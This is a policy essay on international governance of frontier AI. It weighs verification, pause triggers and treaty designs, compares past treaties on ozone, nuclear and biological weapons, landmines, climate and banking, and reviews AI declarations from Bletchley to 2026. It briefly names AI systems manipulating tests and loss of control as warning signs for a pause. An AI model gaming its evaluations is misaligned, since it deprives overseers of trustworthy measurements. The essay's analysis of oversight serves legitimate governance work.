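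A state can easily suppress a report about an accident in its own laboratory, but it has more trouble when an AI system attacks someone abroad, because the victim can also report the attack. An incident channel is therefore better at preventing misunderstandings about visible events than at revealing secret ones, and governments should not treat a lack of reports as evidence of compliance.

### A pact without trust

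Shlomit Wagman thinks these gaps need not prevent an agreement. She formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that neither country benefits from losing control of AI systems, even if they agree on little else, so they should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should move.

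The two governments would agree on early warning signs. If one appeared, developers would have to slow or pause particular work before a dangerous capability emerged. These signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Wagman writes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance is the rational choice.

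In Gan's model, stronger sanctions can make up for a lower chance of detection. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%. If a cheating country also faces sanctions worth about half of its payoff from complying, a 20% chance is enough. But the United States and China would each have to believe that the other would impose those sanctions, and a country might accept heavy economic losses for a permanent military advantage.

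Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to increase a state's power significantly. The larger the increase, the greater the temptation to cheat, and the better detection has to be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach the opposite conclusion about incentives, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That can hold in an assurance game, but even there each side needs some way of knowing what the other is doing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This seems right for audits and large training runs at declared sites, but much less so for secret research.

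Wagman's warning signs have the same weakness. A large increase in computing power leaves traces outside a company, but most of the other signs appear first in its internal records. The company would often be measuring itself and could choose a measure that kept it below the trigger. Wagman recognises that resident evaluators solve this problem within a laboratory but not between rival states. The evaluators would need to report to someone both governments believed.

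Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both governments first meet regularly to exchange information and research on assessing risks, without bargaining over concessions. Red lines and limits on releases would come only after these meetings had restored some trust. Asia Society similarly expects one to two years of work to produce several layers of contact rather than a single arms-control treaty.

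The experts could start with safety techniques. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Friendly meetings can't show whether a rival has a secret data centre, so they don't replace the checks that Wagman's pact needs. But they could lead officials to define and measure the warning signs in the same way.

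### Designs that divide the commitment

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is "conditional" because it restricts a model only after testers find a problem. It would work as follows:

1. AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary. The proposal gives no number.
2. Developers of models above the threshold undergo security and governance audits. Public testers examine the models at intervals during development, with access to at least some of their inner workings.
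3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, the states that have joined must make sure its development stops.

A large training run therefore triggers only the audits, and the pause depends on the institutes' judgement. Scholefield and colleagues also write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, which is a different standard. With today's tests, the institutes may often be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Development would then stop if the developer had to prove safety, and continue if the institutes had to prove danger.

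The nuclear industry has a clearer standard. The American regulator aims for less than one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. Evaluators have no accepted way of calculating a similar figure for an AI model. The treaty also lacks a rule for what happens if American and Chinese institutes disagree. As of early 2025, China had no official national institute, though five organisations did similar work. Governments that signed the treaty now would commit to a procedure without knowing how often it would stop their companies.

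Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, under an agreement governed initially by a council of the United States and China. They don't expect governments to accept this all at once, so an appendix sets out stages leading from the present situation to the full limits. The order depends partly on the verification methods, since inspectors must find chips before they can monitor them, and the monitoring must work before anyone can enforce a cap. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows for smaller first steps that would not yet shut down AI research. It describes many of its numbers as guesses and suggests settling inspection details separately, as states did with the International Atomic Energy Agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

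A staged agreement lets governments learn whether the checks work before they depend on them. But the reasons Scher and colleagues give for an agreement are also reasons not to take long over it. The researchers warn that chips will probably spread and the supply chain become less concentrated, and that AI may speed up its own development. As with voluntary incident reporting, the sequence would be more credible if a date or a test result triggered each new stage.

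Finke supposes that NATO members and China have signed a cap on training, and asks what would end it. The condition for relaxing the cap should reflect whether AI has become safer, and all parties should be able to tell when it has been met. These aims conflict. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but a government that disliked its answer could dispute it.

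The paper therefore recommends a fixed period of limits. The parties would create an organisation at the start, and it would specify the conditions for developing AI safely when the period ends. The first commitment is easier to accept because it is temporary, but this design postpones the most contentious decision, and companies that expected the limits to end could use the time to prepare for a rapid restart.

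A state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Since the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. But a long notice period is dangerous if the rival is a member that has already cheated. In Gan's model, even a two-month delay in restarting makes a pause break down much sooner. The treaty would therefore need to let members respond faster to proven cheating than to other reasons for leaving.

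### What can start before verification is mature

Immature verification is a strong reason to delay some commitments but a poor reason to delay others.

| Step | What other governments need to check | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Very little, since they can try the methods themselves | Now |
| Security and governance audits | Whether the auditors are competent and independent | Now in each country; rivals may not accept the results until later |
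| Reporting of chip sales and large cloud customers | Whether the reports match customs and financial records | Now |
| An international incident channel | Whether each government receives reports from its own companies | Now for contacts; domestic reporting laws have to follow |
| Warning signs that trigger a pause | Companies' internal measurements | Drafting now; the obligation to pause once both sides trust the evaluators |
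| A cap near or above today's largest training runs | Large clusters, including undeclared ones | After a chip count and an agreement on inspections |
| A cap around 10²⁴ FLOP, or limits on research | Small clusters and the work of individual researchers | Only with very intrusive inspections, or after much better methods exist |

The first four steps are useful even if other countries cheat or no cap follows. But a country that obeys a cap can end up worse off than if it had never signed. Governments can still prepare for a cap by negotiating inspection rules and testing them on a few data centres at home.

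Chip reporting is the most urgent preparation. Officials can improve a test or rewrite a definition later, but they would struggle to reconstruct years of unrecorded sales. Inspectors may have to use slower and less reliable means to find chips sold before the registry starts.

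## What earlier treaties show about moving first

Governments have already had to choose between leading and waiting on other dangerous products and activities, and in six of those cases enough time has passed to see what followed.

| Case | Who moved first | Evidence when governments agreed | Major powers | How anyone checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 and 1987 | United States and Nordic countries | A theory, with little measured damage | All joined | National reports and air measurements |
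| Nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1968 | United States | Beyond doubt | United States and Soviet Union joined; China and France waited until 1992 | International inspectors |
| Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972 | United States and Britain | Strong from tests, with little use in war | United States and Soviet Union joined | No inspectorate |
| Landmines, 1997 | Canada | Thousands of casualties a year | United States, Russia and China stayed out | National reports and campaigners |
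| Climate, 1997 | European Union | Strong on the cause, less so on the damage | United States stayed out; China had no limits | Reviewed emissions reports |
| Finance, 2008 to 2010 | G20 governments | Beyond doubt, because the crash had happened | All took part | National supervisors and peer review |

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2011). The United States and some Nordic countries then banned CFCs in most aerosols, years before any treaty (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010).

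The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, covered research, cooperation and monitoring but set no limits. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. The figure was a compromise between American negotiators, who had asked for 95%, and the European Community, which wanted to "wait and learn" and had suggested a freeze.

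The evidence for controls was still thin when countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the argument for controls had rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s, but most scientists thought this "ozone hole" was an anomaly, possibly with natural causes. Benedick had an interest in making the treaty sound bold, and Sunstein describes the data at the time as increasingly alarming. But DeSombre also writes that negotiations began with uncertainty about both the harm and the cost of preventing it.

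Governments signed the Montreal Protocol six months before they had proof that CFCs were destroying ozone. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic hole. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither the decline nor the hole, so its limits were too weak.

The parties could correct the mistake because they had planned for errors. Under the protocol they can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, using regular scientific assessments. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The parties try to reach consensus first, but a large enough majority can decide. The new limit then binds every party without further ratification. They used this procedure in 1997, according to a decision in the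 University of Oregon's treaty collection. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. By 2005 the parties had extended the list from eight chemicals to more than 90. An AI treaty could use a procedure similar to the one for tightening limits to adjust its compute threshold.

The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Article 4 controls trade with non-parties (NUS Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 2019), so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" needing a "rich man's solution". Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, money from a fund set up by richer countries. The fund began with $240 million and had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023.

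UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports that the treaty's 198 parties have phased out 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. It projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, while NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) puts the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades (WMO, 2026), but an unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Paul Newman, a scientist on NASA's ozone team, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals it did in 2000 (ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)).

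Compliance with the Montreal Protocol depends mainly on countries' own reports. The parties did not adopt a procedure for dealing with violations until 1992, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*. But scientists can also check emissions by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

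Leading on the Montreal Protocol cost the United States unusually little compared with the expected benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars. If the United States had made the cuts alone, its benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. Even if these figures were far too optimistic, the country stood to gain from making the cuts whether or not others followed. American companies had also made progress on substitutes by 1986, and their opposition weakened. Megumi Seki of the UN's ozone secretariat says in Mongabay's *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021) that the protocol would not have worked if alternatives hadn't existed.

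Public alarm seems to have mattered less. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Americans polled a few months after the signing ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems. Governments therefore don't always need a frightened public before they can agree on binding limits.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls were settled. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union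 and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The United States proposed the Baruch Plan ten months after Hiroshima, when the danger of nuclear weapons was clear. The proposal was detailed, but each side feared that the other would gain an advantage while the plan came into force. Stalin had already ordered a bomb programme, so it isn't clear that any American offer would have succeeded.

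Governments then tried something smaller. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953 to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It had few facilities to inspect in its early years. Ireland meanwhile campaigned at the UN for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both superpowers more aware of the danger. They agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It gave the IAEA the job of checking that members without nuclear weapons were not diverting material to make them.

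President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine are thought to have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American security guarantees to allies and the difficulty of making a bomb. The treaty came too late to prevent five countries from testing one. It also set no numerical limits for those five, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

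The inspections also had a gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme alongside the activities it declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but countries choose whether to accept it.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons eventually followed the pattern of small first steps that the GCSP commentary describes, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years after Baruch's proposal.

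### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought such weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear arms, and worried that poorer states could make them cheaply. Britain had already proposed a treaty, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the same treaty cover chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

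The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was only in 1992 that President Yeltsin admitted the truth.

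Nixon's decision helped to produce a treaty in less than three years but failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had really ended their biological weapons program. The Soviet Union had no reliable way to check, so the American example could not reassure it.

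The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because it didn't think it needed them. It would run a much greater risk if it gave up frontier AI development on the same terms. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent six years negotiating inspection rules, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention remained weak decades after it was signed.

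### Landmines

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Earlier talks had worked by consensus and produced only restrictions on how armies could use mines. Canada and its partners bypassed those talks and wrote rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and refused to sign when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Ottawa Convention without the United States, Russia or China.

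More than 160 countries eventually joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The number had risen to nearly 5,800 by 2023, largely because of new wars. These figures can't isolate the treaty's effect, since casualties also depend on where wars are fought and how much governments spend on clearing mines.

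Campaigners say that the 1997 mine ban treaty stigmatised mines even among countries that never joined. The United States, one of those countries, had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, so its restraint is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. That restraint also had limits, since in November 2024 the United States decided to supply mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

The treaty came under much greater strain after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. A country normally has to give six months' notice to leave, but one at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this.

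Canada's success with the mine ban treaty is the best precedent for a coalition of middle powers, but the countries that joined could save lives without the great powers because they had their own mines to destroy and minefields to clear. A coalition without frontier developers could not reduce the danger from AI in the same way. The withdrawals from the treaty also suggest that members may abandon a limit when they feel threatened by a country that never accepted it.

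### Climate

Climate negotiators followed the ozone model, agreeing a framework convention in 1992 and adding binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. As a group, industrialised countries were to reduce their emissions to 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The targets were cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan, while developing countries, including China, had no targets.

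Several months before the final talks on the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate unanimously opposed any agreement that would harm the American economy or set new emissions limits for developed countries without also limiting developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it for ratification. The Foreign Service Journal concludes that an American government usually fails when it tries to use international negotiations to lead its own domestic policy.

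Kyoto's exemption for developing countries can't fully explain why the United States never ratified it. The Montreal Protocol also gave those countries more time, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. Sunstein argues that the main difference was costs and benefits. Ozone protection was expected to bring Americans large benefits at low cost, while prominent projections suggested that Kyoto would cost them a lot and benefit them little. Many countries that accepted Kyoto targets had promised little beyond what economic changes had already achieved.

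The United States and Europe also swapped roles between the two treaties. Europe had resisted limits on CFCs, partly to protect its chemical companies, but favoured limits on greenhouse gases. A government's leadership on one problem is therefore a poor guide to whether it will lead on another where the costs fall differently.

The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in a 2016 study that all 36 countries that took full part in its first period had complied, though nine needed credits for reductions made elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of industry in former communist countries. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

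Early leadership under the Kyoto Protocol had some lasting benefits. Governments developed common ways to count emissions, and the European Union started a carbon market in 2005 that has continued past the protocol's first targets. But the protocol's limits covered a shrinking share of global emissions.

### The 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis is the clearest case of agreement after a disaster, and Andy Burnham has cited the response to it as a model for AI. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008, and G20 leaders held their first summit two months later. In April 2009 they met in London and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulation. By the end of 2010 regulators had agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold. The standards raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% of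 a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer that banks can draw on in bad times.

The Basel banking standards did not require a treaty. They have no legal force until each country writes them into its own rules, and some countries were still doing so more than 15 years after the 2008 financial crisis. The standards mattered because national supervisors already had power over banks. Few governments have comparable power over AI developers.

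Older institutions also contributed a lot to the speed. Central bankers had been meeting in the Basel Committee since 1974, and the Financial Stability Board replaced a forum created in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. As Wilkinson and colleagues note, regulators adopted a scoring system for the world's most important banks. A bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. The threshold is a working example of a trigger agreed in advance, though regulators designed it after the disaster.

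Waiting was expensive. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and many people lost their jobs or homes. Poorer countries that suffered from the crisis also had little influence over the new rules. Governments could at least rescue banks and restart lending, but a similar recovery might not be possible after the worst AI disasters.

### Leading, waiting and preparing

The ozone treaty supports leading. The first mover caused a large part of the problem, gained even from acting alone, and belonged to a growing group that other countries wanted to trade with. The landmine treaty supports leading by middle powers where each country can reduce the harm on its own territory. The biological weapons case counts against giving something up in the hope that a rival will do the same. Kyoto shows the risk of a coalition accepting costly limits before the largest contributors to the problem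 have agreed to theirs.

The rules for bringing each treaty into force show how far its drafters insisted on the countries that mattered.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify before it took effect | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same three and 19 others | 1975 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 countries or more, with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | 1989 |
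| Ottawa Convention | Any 40 countries | 1999 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 2005 |

The Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force rule made it very hard for the treaty to start without both the United States and the European Community. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without the United States, but only if Russia joined, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position. A frontier AI treaty would work like Montreal if it took effect only once countries with a set share of computing power had joined, and that share was high enough to require both the United States and China. Participation alone isn't enough when members can cheat in secret, as they could under the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it had the right countries from the start.

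Two cases give some support for waiting. The superpowers agreed on non-proliferation only after a frightening crisis, and financial reform followed a crash. But the delay allowed more countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and governments can't reverse a nuclear test the way a bailout can reverse some financial losses.

The ozone case shows that waiting for clear evidence can also fail. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect before ozone suddenly collapsed. American and Japanese satellites gave no warning because their computers automatically rejected readings far below what the models predicted. If harm appears only after a threshold, or monitoring systems discard unexpected readings, a long period without visible harm isn't good evidence of safety.

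Preparing has the broadest support from past cases. The Vienna Convention, the IAEA and the Basel Committee all existed before governments were ready for their strongest commitments, and each made those commitments easier to reach or carry out. But the 1992 climate convention gave negotiators much the same start as Vienna had, and the Kyoto Protocol still failed to include the United States. Preparation helped most when governments later found an agreement that suited the main powers.

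### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to isolate the effect of timing. The ozone and climate cases, for instance, differed in the cost of action, the number of polluters and the availability of substitutes, so nobody can tell how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from moving early. Governments may also lead mainly when success looks likely, which would make leadership look more effective than it is. Scott Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties gives similar reason for caution, since it predicts wide participation where countries have less to gain by staying out.

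People also remember successful treaties more readily than failed ones. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When they tried to renew the ban in 1907, aircraft looked much more useful, and several major powers, including Germany and France, declined to sign. Few discussions of AI mention this attempt, although it concerned a new technology whose military value was growing. Proposals that never reached a conference are even harder to count.

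AI also changes faster than anything these treaties controlled. IAEA inspectors have for decades used eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country might make a bomb, but no compute threshold could last that long. The computation used to train the largest AI models has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would increase 25-fold in two years, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

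Governments built nuclear and biological weapons themselves, so they could stop by giving an order. Frontier AI, like CFCs, is made by private companies, whose interests can enter the negotiations. Benedick, for example, recalls finding an official European instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Belfield thinks that regulators could focus on five to ten very large AI companies, and that these companies' huge, visible data centres make nuclear material a useful comparison. One limit of that comparison is that a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied.

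AI also differs from these cases in its commercial value. Biological weapons and landmines had almost no civilian market. CFCs had a large one, but their makers could sell substitutes to the same customers. An AI company may have no safer product that does the same work as its best model. Banking regulation is a closer parallel, because regulators wanted banks to keep lending but with larger safety margins. They could set those margins as capital ratios, whereas AI regulators have no agreed measure of how safe a model is.

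## What AI declarations and agreements since 2023 have delivered

Governments have been making international promises about advanced AI since November 2023. Most are political declarations, so the fairest way to judge them is by what governments and companies did afterwards.

| Instrument | Convener | Signatories or members | Notable absences | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
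| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | None | A scientific report; the first safety institutes |
| Seoul statements, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies on separate commitments | China | None | Company safety frameworks, but no shared risk thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Council of Europe | US, Britain, EU and others; Canada and Japan later | China, India | Binding once in force | Not in force a year after it opened |
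| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | United States | Nine countries and the EU | China | None | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | 61 countries, including China | US, Britain | None | A public-interest AI foundation |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Open to all UN members | None, though the US later opposed the panel | Creates bodies but no duties to limit AI | A 40-member panel; a first meeting in Geneva |
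| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None of the main AI powers | None | Voluntary projects, mostly on access to AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Finland and Norway | 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | None | Support from the UN secretary-general; no new institution yet |
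| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | US and China | All others | Political undertaking | A further exchange due by November |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | Six countries and ten companies | US, China; Google, Meta | None | No published timetable |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home, but set no deadlines. Britain also launched its testing institute and the international scientific report there, and both still exist. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with several leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

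Companies made the most specific promises six months later in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would publish a safety framework before the next summit. Each promised to name the level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in the last days before the Paris summit of February 2025, which suggests the deadline had some effect. Others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, missed it. The International AI Safety Report later counted 12 companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025.

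The governments at Seoul did worse. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would develop proposals on thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the Paris summit, but they did not agree on any. This left each company to decide what level of risk was intolerable and whether its own model had reached it.

The Paris summit had other priorities, and its results, though real, do not make frontier models safer to build. Sixty-one countries signed a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to Digi24's *Zeci de țări au semnat, la Paris, acordul pentru o inteligență artificială*. President Macron launched Current AI, a foundation to widen access to data and support open-source tools. Eleven governments backed it, and it started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropists and companies. A group of companies also supported a plan to invest €150 billion in European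 AI over five years.

A year later, some campaigners thought the New Delhi summit was following the same course as Paris. TV BUS's *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad*, an appeal whose signatories wanted binding rules, complained that the programme treated regulation as a brake on innovation. It was published as the summit opened, before there were any results to judge, but the declaration that followed was mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. The United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris statement, both signed this one.

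The number of signatories has been a poor measure of progress on safety. Roughly three times as many countries signed the New Delhi text as signed Bletchley's, but it called for less on frontier risk. The two more specific texts of autumn 2026 started with 20 and six countries. The comparison is rough because the conveners chose whom to invite, and Britain deliberately kept Bletchley small. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley text, which was devoted to frontier risk, but they have not both signed any later multilateral declaration in the table devoted to that subject.

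### The convention and the standing bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the only treaty in the table. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. A year after opening, it did not have enough ratifications.

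Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about frontier AI. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban particular uses. National defence is outside its scope, and a party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". It has no compute threshold, no testing of models before release and no inspectorate, so a government could comply fully while a company on its territory trained a model that nobody outside the company had examined.

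The UN's contribution is slower and broader. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel is to summarise evidence without recommending policy, and its remit excludes military AI. When the assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The dialogue first met in Geneva that July. By late September the panel had issued its first thematic brief, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had invited staff from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to take part in its work.

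That invitation points to the panel's main difficulty. Much of the evidence on frontier risks is inside companies, and the panel can't compel anyone to hand it over. It can offer a scientific summary that countries without their own testers helped commission. That summary could matter if governments ever have to agree that a model has crossed a risk threshold, but they have not yet used it that way.

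The network of safety institutes has done the most practical work. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results, first on an open model in 2024 and later on models in several languages and on AI agents. The members learned how much small differences in method can change a score, which governments need to know before they can accept each other's results. But the exercises don't require any company to submit a model, and China, which has the second-largest group of frontier developers, isn't a member.

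### The call for control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their joint statement on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The Dutch government published it the next day, so some accounts give the later date.

Reports of the call also give different numbers of signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives 20 countries and the EU, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) gives 22 political leaders. The original list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains most of the difference. Its 22 names include Ursula von der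 Leyen, who signed for the Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland, so they represent 20 countries and the Commission. The figure of 21 probably counts Finland twice, although another country could have joined overnight, since the statement was open to new signatories.

The leaders made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
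2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third demand goes further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. An institution that convenes states when a threshold is reached would be a version of the triggers that supporters of preparing recommend. But the leaders asked governments only to explore the idea, and they named no threshold. As the Hindustan Times points out, the statement creates no agency or testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate all the details.

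The first demand calls for mandatory testing but is addressed to companies, which can't make anything mandatory for their competitors. Only legislators can do that, and the signatories did not promise to legislate, so a prime minister who had signed would break no commitment by changing nothing at home.

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign, though all six had signed at Bletchley. Half of the 20 countries on the September list, including Norway, Finland and South Africa, had not signed at Bletchley. The coalition is therefore partly new and includes governments that earlier summits had left out. In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned the country's absence in its headline.

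AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thought the approach was a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports him saying that the EU and the American government could already act by enforcing European AI law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November gives him some support, since a single state went to court within two months of the statement. However, a prosecutor usually acts after a breach, and most of the 20 signatories have no frontier developer to prosecute. For them, standards that other countries also apply may be the only protection available.

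### Washington and Beijing

Only the United States and China are parties to the September agreement, but they matter most for any limit on frontier models.

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to open talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office. The two presidents did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was useful partly because it was so narrow, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

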